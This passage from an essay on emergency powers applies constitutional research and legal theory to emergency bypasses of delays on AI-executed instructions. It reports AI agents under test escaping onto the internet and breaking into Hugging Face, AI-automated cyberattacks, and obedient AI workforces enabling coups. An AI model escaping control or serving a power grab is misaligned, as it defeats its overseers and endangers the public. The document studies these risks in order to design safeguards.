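Governments do not choose when earthquakes happen, so studying natural disasters avoids part of this problem. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Emergencies* examines whether fewer people die in disasters when the constitution gives the government stronger emergency powers. The data cover 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, with 1,511 observations, each for one country in a year when it had a significant disaster.

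Bjørnskov and Voigt scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the emergency powers it gives a government. The score is the average of three parts: the powers to dissolve parliament, to suspend rights, and to seize property or censor the media. They then compared death tolls, controlling for the number of people affected, population, income, form of government and other differences.

More people died where governments had more power. The estimated effect on the logarithm of deaths was 0.807, which works out as follows:

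| Change in the constitution | Change in the score | Estimated difference in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three parts, from none to full | 0.33 | About 31% more |
| All three parts, from none to full | 1 | About 124% more |

For all three parts together, the 95 percent range is wide, from about 25 percent to 300 percent more deaths. The power to suspend rights had the clearest link to deaths. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no significant difference overall.

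Bjørnskov and Voigt interpret the result as cause and effect, arguing that governments use disasters for other purposes instead of concentrating on rescue. They also checked whether countries that suffer more from disasters write more permissive constitutions, and found almost no relationship.

That check does not rule out every other explanation. A country with weak institutions may both adopt sweeping emergency powers and respond badly to floods, and figures for income and form of government only partly measure that weakness. The study also mainly compares countries with one another, because constitutions rarely change much over two decades.

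The result did not differ significantly depending on whether a government had declared an emergency. If the powers themselves cost lives, we would expect them to do so mainly when they are in force. Bjørnskov and Voigt note that their estimates for declared emergencies are much less precise, so they could have missed a difference. The study is better evidence that broad powers do not save lives than that they cost lives.

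### Can law bind emergency power?

Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi party, thought that law could not fully control emergency power. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt argued that no rule can describe every emergency in advance or list what it will take to overcome one, so someone must decide when an emergency exists and how to respond.

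The National Emergencies Act, which leaves "emergency" undefined, fits the first part of this argument. South Korea fits less easily, because Yoon decided on the exception and the Assembly reversed him within hours. A follower of Schmitt could reply that the Assembly, or perhaps the soldiers, had been sovereign all along. But then the theory can identify the sovereign only after the struggle is over, and cannot predict who will win.

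Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, share Schmitt's doubt that law can restrain the executive, but they do not think this leaves a leader unrestrained. In *The Executive Unbound*, they argue that legislatures act too slowly and courts defer too much to control a modern president. They think the main constraints are elections, public opinion and the president's need for credibility.

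In Canada, union pressure got rid of an Ontario override in days, while litigation over Quebec's Bill 21 took seven years. In the Iran war, Trump ignored a resolution that both houses of Congress had passed.

The 2025 tariffs are harder for them to explain, because Trump ended them on the day the Supreme Court ruled against him. They could answer that he would have lost too much support by defying the Court and that he had other tariff laws to use. The 2019 border emergency is a stronger objection, because it would have ended if Congress had kept its original veto. Some members might have voted differently if their votes had been decisive, but the legal rule still determined how much political opposition was needed to end the emergency.

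Most governments also appear to keep to the formal rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, examined 853 declarations and identified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common in autocracies and after political turmoil. The other 87 percent may have been lawful partly because the law required so little, as it does in the United States.

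Bruce Ackerman's plan uses law to make political opposition more effective. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes letting the executive act alone for a week or two after a terrorist attack. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Further extensions would last two months each, with the first requiring 60 percent of the vote, the second 70 percent, and all later ones 80 percent. At that last stage, 21 of 100 American senators could end an emergency, whereas it now takes 67 to override a president's veto.

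France shows how much support for emergency powers depends on the public mood. The votes in November 2015 and July 2016 had about 99 and 95 percent support, enough for any stage of Ackerman's scale of rising majorities. But in May 2016, with few deputies present, the third extension passed by 46 votes to 20, just under the 70 percent Ackerman would require for a third extension. More deputies would probably have attended if his rule had been in force. If the extension had failed, the emergency would have ended weeks before the attack in Nice, and the government could have declared a new one afterward.

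Requiring rising majorities for renewal, like any sunset, suits a danger that normally fades, which the flaw in Balancer's code would not have done. It would also work badly for long-running sanctions, since just over a fifth of the legislature could unfreeze a foreign official's money by voting against renewal.

In his reply, *Self-Defeating Proposals*, Vermeule argued that if Ackerman's rule were an ordinary statute, a legislature too frightened to refuse an extension could repeal it. David Cole, another law professor, objected on moral grounds in *The Priority of Morality* (2004). Ackerman would let the government detain suspects for up to 45 days without the evidence it normally needs, and Cole argued that a legislative vote does not make it fair to lock up innocent people.

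Oren Gross, a law professor, would leave the ordinary rules as they are. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argues that officials may have to break the law in an extreme crisis, but that they should admit it openly and ask the public to approve what they did. The public might re-elect, pardon or punish them. Because officials cannot know which, Gross expects them to break the law only when the need is great. Machiavelli feared instead that breaking the rules would become a habit.

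Few officials in the eight cases behaved as Gross recommends. The FBI unit acted outside the law, but in secret, and the bureau later looked for a legal argument for some of what it had done. The Obama administration redefined "hostilities" to continue bombing Libya instead of admitting that it had passed the deadline. Officials have little reason to admit that an action was illegal if they can find a lawyer to call it legal.

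In Gross's solution, an official breaks the law and accepts the punishment. The closest match is the response to the Cetus theft on the Sui blockchain, where the operators of the network's computers froze most of the stolen money and a vote later approved its recovery. Gross's solution was impossible at Compound because nobody there could break the timelock, even if they were willing to answer for it afterward.

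## An emergency bypass for delays on AI-executed instructions

A company or government agency might make its AI system wait 48 hours before carrying out a high-stakes instruction, such as paying a large sum to a new recipient, dismissing staff or changing the software that runs a power grid. It would then have to decide who may skip the wait, and on what grounds. Most of the evidence on emergency bypasses comes from older ones, in which people usually carried out the instructions, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

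### Why organizations want a bypass in 2026

A 48-hour delay will keep defenders from responding in time to an attack that takes minutes. According to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of December 5, hackers have used AI since at least October to attack organizations around the world. Signs of such an attack include faster decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered passwords and other credentials. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the federal cybersecurity agency has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

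Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency now wants organizations to install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An organization that makes its AI wait 48 hours before changing any software cannot follow that advice.

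These attacks are a good reason to have a bypass, but "we are under attack" would be a poor trigger. A bank or a government department could truthfully say that on almost any day, so the bypass would never close. A better trigger would be that waiting to carry out the particular instruction would cause serious harm.

AI also increases the amount of work that people have to check. In a speech prepared for November 3, the NCSC's chief, Richard Horne, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Somebody may have to approve each change before an organization installs it. Horne's figures do not show how far behind the reviewers are.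 But if reviewers can check 200 changes a month and AI systems propose 1,000, the backlog will grow by 800 a month, and staff will look for a way around the review.

### A thousand delayed instructions

Suppose an organization has a delay rule that covers 1,000 instructions a month, and 10 of them are real emergencies that go through the bypass. Staff also wrongly claim an emergency for 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50. Of the roughly 60 bypasses a month, five in six are unjustified, even though staff handled 95 percent of the ordinary instructions correctly.

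| Non-urgent instructions wrongly claimed as emergencies | Wrong claims | All bypasses | Unjustified share of bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 5% | 50 | 60 | 83% |
| 20% | 198 | 208 | 95% |

Real emergencies are so rare in this example that even a slight tendency to exaggerate makes false claims outnumber them. These claims need not be lies, since a manager with a deadline may sincerely feel that the matter is urgent. The organization might also think the system is working well, because the bypass rate is only 6 percent.

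### When skipping the wait pays

A user who cares only about the consequences will skip the wait whenever

*W > A × P*

- **W** is what waiting costs the user.
- **A** is the chance that someone audits the bypass.
- **P** is the penalty for an unjustified claim.

This assumes that an audit always exposes a false claim. In the table below, waiting 48 hours costs the user $500 in lost time and missed targets, and a shorter delay costs proportionally less.

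| Situation | W | A | P | A × P | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors check every bypass | $500 | 100% | $2,000 | $2,000 | Waits |
| They check one in ten | $500 | 10% | $2,000 | $200 | Skips |
| One in ten, with a larger penalty | $500 | 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 | Waits |
| One in ten, with an 8-hour delay | $83 | 10% | $2,000 | $200 | Waits |
| Nobody can punish the user | $500 | 100% | $0 | $0 | Skips |

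An organization can therefore discourage false claims by auditing more, punishing more or shortening the delay, but only a shorter delay also helps people who follow the rules.

The chance of an audit depends on how many bypasses there are. Suppose auditors can check 60 bypasses a month. With 1,000 instructions and 60 bypasses, they can check every bypass. If AI raises the volume to 10,000 instructions and nothing else changes, staff will make about 595 emergency claims and auditors will reach only one in ten. The expected penalty falls from $2,000 to about $200, so people now gain by skipping the delay, and each person who starts doing so makes an audit less likely for everyone else. With these figures, the deterrent fails once there are more than 240 bypasses a month. A bypass that works well can therefore break down just because an AI system handles more instructions, even if no one has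 become less honest.

Raising the penalty is in theory the cheapest solution, but it can also stop people from reporting real emergencies. Suppose auditors check every bypass and wrongly reject one genuine claim in ten, and the penalty is $10,000. An honest user then faces an expected penalty of $1,000 for reporting a real emergency. If waiting would cost her only $500, she has a reason to wait, even if the delay costs her employer a million dollars.

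The condition assumes that people are more calculating than they are. Many follow a rule because they think it is right, while others skip the wait out of habit. The condition does fit the FBI's emergency letters, whose signers had little reason to expect an audit.

### Eight design elements

No single safeguard covers both honest mistakes and deliberate abuse. The table marks how much of the case for each one rests on evidence.

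| Element | What it prevents | What it costs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certifier who does not gain from the action | Claims that only save the user time | Someone has to be on call | Some evidence: governments declare fewer emergencies when more people must agree |
| A short list of permitted actions | The worst results of a false claim | Unforeseen emergencies fall outside it | Individual cases, such as the paralyzing drug in Vanderbilt's cabinet |
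| Separate rules for halting and expediting | Broad powers granted just to allow a quick stop | More mistaken halts | Mostly reasoning, with some cases |
| Automatic expiry | Emergencies that outlast the danger | The power may lapse too soon | Evidence on both sides |
| Harder approval for repeated use | One emergency stretched by renewals | Long emergencies become harder to manage | Reasoning |
| Prompt review with power to undo | Users keeping what a false claim gained them | Reviewers' time, and disruption | Individual cases, such as emergency surveillance |
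| A published bypass rate that forces repair | A slow drift into routine use | A temptation to hide bypasses | Evidence that publication alone is not enough; the forced repair is reasoning |
| A standing fast lane | Routine work passed off as an emergency | Lighter review of everything in the lane | Evidence from hospital logs and FBI software |

#### The certifier and the list

If the finance director wants a payment to go out early, a duty officer in another department could decide whether it is an emergency. In the example of 1,000 instructions, an officer who rejected four in five wrong claims would cut the number of unjustified bypasses from 50 to 10, and half of the remaining 20 bypasses would be justified. If the officer also rejected one in ten genuine claims, one real emergency a month would have to wait.

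A certifier who cannot check the facts, or who depends on the applicant for promotion, will approve almost anything. An impostor faking an emergency can also sound official. The FBI warns of a similar trick, in which attackers' traffic may carry friendly labels such as "authorized" and "security-scan". To guard against impostors, the certifier should call the applicant back on a number already on file.

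The certifier's power should cover only a short list of actions, chosen in advance and reversible where possible. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes something similar for automated power grids, heating and traffic lights. Operators would prepare a safe fallback for each system and test it in drills. In a power shortage, for example, the fallback would share out the power cuts and spare clinics and elevators.

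Even a tested fallback has drawbacks. In Mushkani's simulation of an electricity shortage, the total cuts stayed the same, but cuts to customers with medical or accessibility needs fell from 49.7 to 14.2 megawatt-hours while cuts to everyone else rose from 26.8 to 62.3.

For an AI system in an office, the list might include isolating a server, restoring yesterday's backup and paying a known supplier up to a limit. It should exclude dismissals, payments to new recipients and the deletion of logs. It should also exclude changes to the bypass itself, because otherwise one false claim of an emergency could remove every other safeguard. When an emergency eventually requires an action that is not on the list, a second certifier could approve it. This takes longer but avoids giving one person a general power.

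#### Halting and expediting

The FBI wants organizations to contain AI-driven attacks automatically but to have a person approve payments (Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). This advice makes it easier to stop an action than to speed one up. Automatic halts can still block the wrong target. In its notice, the FBI tells organizations to investigate before they block an internet address, because an address that attackers once used may now belong to a harmless service.

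People with the power to stop something do not always use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. That figure may overstate the problem, because incidents stopped early are less likely to get into a database of harms. It still suggests that people halt AI systems too rarely, so an organization should give many people clear permission to do so.

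People should be able to halt a system before they understand the whole problem. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Restarting a stopped system also needs rules. Of the 40 AI laws and policies Perez surveyed, only seven had binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explained when it may start again. Switching off the software that enforces the 48-hour wait should count as expediting, because every waiting instruction would go ahead at once.

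#### Expiry and repeated use

A declared emergency that covers many instructions needs an end date. Mushkani's proposal links the length of an override to who orders it:

| Who orders the override | On what ground | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer on duty | An immediate danger | 4 hours |
| A city official | Measures of fairness, access or service quality cross a set limit | 72 hours |
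| A standing board that includes residents | Serious and persistent harm | 30 days |

These overrides mainly halt an automated system, either by pausing it or by switching it to a fallback. An organization could adapt them to bypass delays by letting one certifier open the bypass for four hours, requiring two from different departments for a second period, and sending any further request to the board of directors. Ackerman's rising majorities also make each extension harder to approve. Mushkani tested the fallbacks only in simulations, which cannot show whether officials would respect the limits.

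The approval rule should count earlier emergencies with the same cause or applicant, so that a new declaration doesn't restart the clock. Someone can still get around this by describing the cause differently each time. The rule would also make a long cyberattack harder to fight on its second day than on its first, although by then the organization has had time to bring in more approvers.

The power to halt a system needs a different rule, as Balancer's expired pause powers showed. Each halt should end automatically, but the power to order a new one can last as long as the system runs.

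#### Review, publication and the fast lane

Reviewing sixty bypasses a month, at half an hour each, would take about 30 hours. That is a manageable workload, and reviewing every case within a day or two makes an audit certain. Reviewers should also be able to undo the actions taken. If they reverse every unjustified action, a user has little to gain from a false claim, even without a penalty.

Some actions can be made reversible in advance. For instance, the AI could send an urgent payment to a holding account and release it to the supplier once the review is over. That protects the money but does not help a supplier who needs cash today. Speed also makes actions harder to undo, because other AI systems may have acted on the result within an hour. If nobody can reverse an action, a second person should approve it beforehand.

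An organization should publish its bypass rate and commit to acting on a high one. For example, after two months above 3 percent, it might have to find the most common type of bypass and either shorten the delay for it, hire more reviewers or tighten the trigger. The 3 percent is a guess, and each organization would have to set its own figure. Managers under pressure to keep the rate down may discourage genuine emergency claims or move instructions into a category with no delay, so auditors should also sample instructions that did not go through the bypass.

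The repair will often be a permanent fast lane, a shorter review for tasks that are regularly urgent. Security fixes are the obvious candidate. A fix might need automated tests and one reviewer's approval within two hours, without anyone having to claim an emergency. If 30 of the 50 wrong claims in the example were for security fixes, a fast lane would leave about 30 bypasses, of which 10 would be genuine. But staff may start to label other changes as security fixes, and an attacker who hides malicious code in an update will also benefit from the lighter review. The organization should define the lane narrowly and fully review a sample of the changes that go through it.

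### When the person in charge invents the emergency

Most of these safeguards assume that someone can punish or overrule the person who makes a false claim. A chief executive or president who makes one may expect no penalty, and may also be able to replace the certifier, dismiss the reviewers and order engineers to rewrite the list.

Until now, leaders have needed other people to carry out their orders. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, the troops' reluctance helped defeat him. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that dependence on soldiers, police and officials who may refuse is an important protection against tyranny, and that replacing them with obedient AI agents would weaken it. The paper cites *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which warns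 that a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader with a fully obedient AI workforce would need far fewer human supporters.

An organization can prepare for this in three ways, though the case for them is largely reasoning:

1. **An outside certifier.** When the person in charge claims the emergency, someone whom that person cannot dismiss should decide. In a company this could be an independent director, and in a government a judge or a committee of the legislature.
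2. **A delay on changing the rules.** Any change to the bypass, the list or the certifier should wait the full ordinary period, with no emergency exception. Otherwise a leader can change the rules first and use the new ones an hour later.
3. **Immediate notice.** The software should tell the board, the legislature or a court as soon as anyone claims an emergency, so that opponents can act while it still matters.

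Of the three measures, the delay on changing the rules has the most serious drawback. If the outside certifier is corrupt or dies in the disaster, nobody can appoint another for 48 hours, so the organization should name several substitutes in advance. All three measures also depend on outsiders who are willing to act. A frightened legislature may approve whatever the leader asks for, and board members may owe their seats to the chief executive.

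Outsiders may also be unable to assess an order from the top. On June 12, 2026, according to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable AI models, citing national security. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on July 1, after adding a safeguard against the weakness that worried officials. The danger may have been real, and because the order halted a service, most of the disruption ended when access returned. But the government did not publish the order or its legal basis, so users who lost the service could not judge whether the government's reasons were good. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law.

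### Should the AI check the claim?

The AI that receives the instruction could act as a further check. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, to refuse illegal orders. An "AI henchman", their term for an agent that obeys its boss whatever the law says, would follow the law only to keep its boss out of trouble. If its boss can't be punished, it has no reason to obey the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, therefore think that before giving AI agents power, governments should verify that they will obey the law "even when instructed not to".

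Their main argument concerns deterrence. Many human officials refuse to carry out illegal orders partly because they may go to prison, a fear AI agents don't have. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that the scholars at the workshop disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain companies that use AI agents, but few disputed that the threat of liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

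An AI also has time to examine every claim. At 10,000 instructions a month, human auditors in the example could check only one bypass in ten, whereas an AI could check all 595 before acting. It would do best with questions of fact and procedure, such as whether the certifier has signed or whether the network logs show an attack. In the FBI case, a system with access to the files could have detected that nobody had requested most of the subpoenas mentioned in the letters. In South Korea, it could have detected that the president had not properly consulted his Cabinet.

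Judging whether an emergency exists is much harder for an AI than legal reasoning, which AI systems have become good at. According to the workshop report, an OpenAI model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in spring 2025; an earlier model had earned no better than a B in 2022. But an exam supplies the facts, while a person who invents an emergency relies on false ones and may control what the AI sees.

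Having an AI follow the law may not help either, because an AI that followed the National Emergencies Act perfectly would usually have to accept the president's word that there was an emergency.

Where the law does set a limit, somebody has to interpret it, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways an AI could do so. It could rely on its own reading, but it may then reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but disputes over many rules that bind a president never reach a court, as with the meaning of "hostilities" in the Libya campaign. The prediction would also have to exclude improper ways of winning, such as bribing a judge or persuading the president to grant a pardon.

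O'Keefe and colleagues leave several other problems open. A president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and a statute that makes AI agents refuse his interpretation may intrude on that authority. Judges could also gain too much power, because a single ruling might change the behavior of every law-following agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. They think perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal is that the requirement could slow the government's use of AI.

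The workshop's participants raised a related worry about rigid enforcement. People break minor rules all the time, and legislators often write laws without expecting them to be applied in every case. Rigid enforcement is a bigger problem in emergencies, because an AI that follows the exact wording of an exception might refuse to help in a disaster that the legislators did not foresee. An AI that follows the law's purpose has more freedom to help, but it is also easier to talk into acting when it shouldn't.

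These objections are strongest against an AI that refuses an instruction altogether. With a delay in place, the AI can take the milder step of declining to skip the wait. The instruction then goes through the ordinary channel, and the AI carries it out 48 hours later unless somebody stops it. Wrongly declining delays the action by two days, which can still be a disaster in a real emergency, so a human certifier should be able to overrule the AI and record the reason. If the person in charge made the claim of an emergency, only the outside certifier should have that power.

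The AI should not be able to approve a bypass alone. Otherwise, anyone who deceived it would not have to deceive anyone else, and if many organizations used the same model, the same false story might work on all of them. The arrangement also fails if a leader can quickly replace the AI with a more obedient one, so replacing or retraining it should be subject to the full delay.
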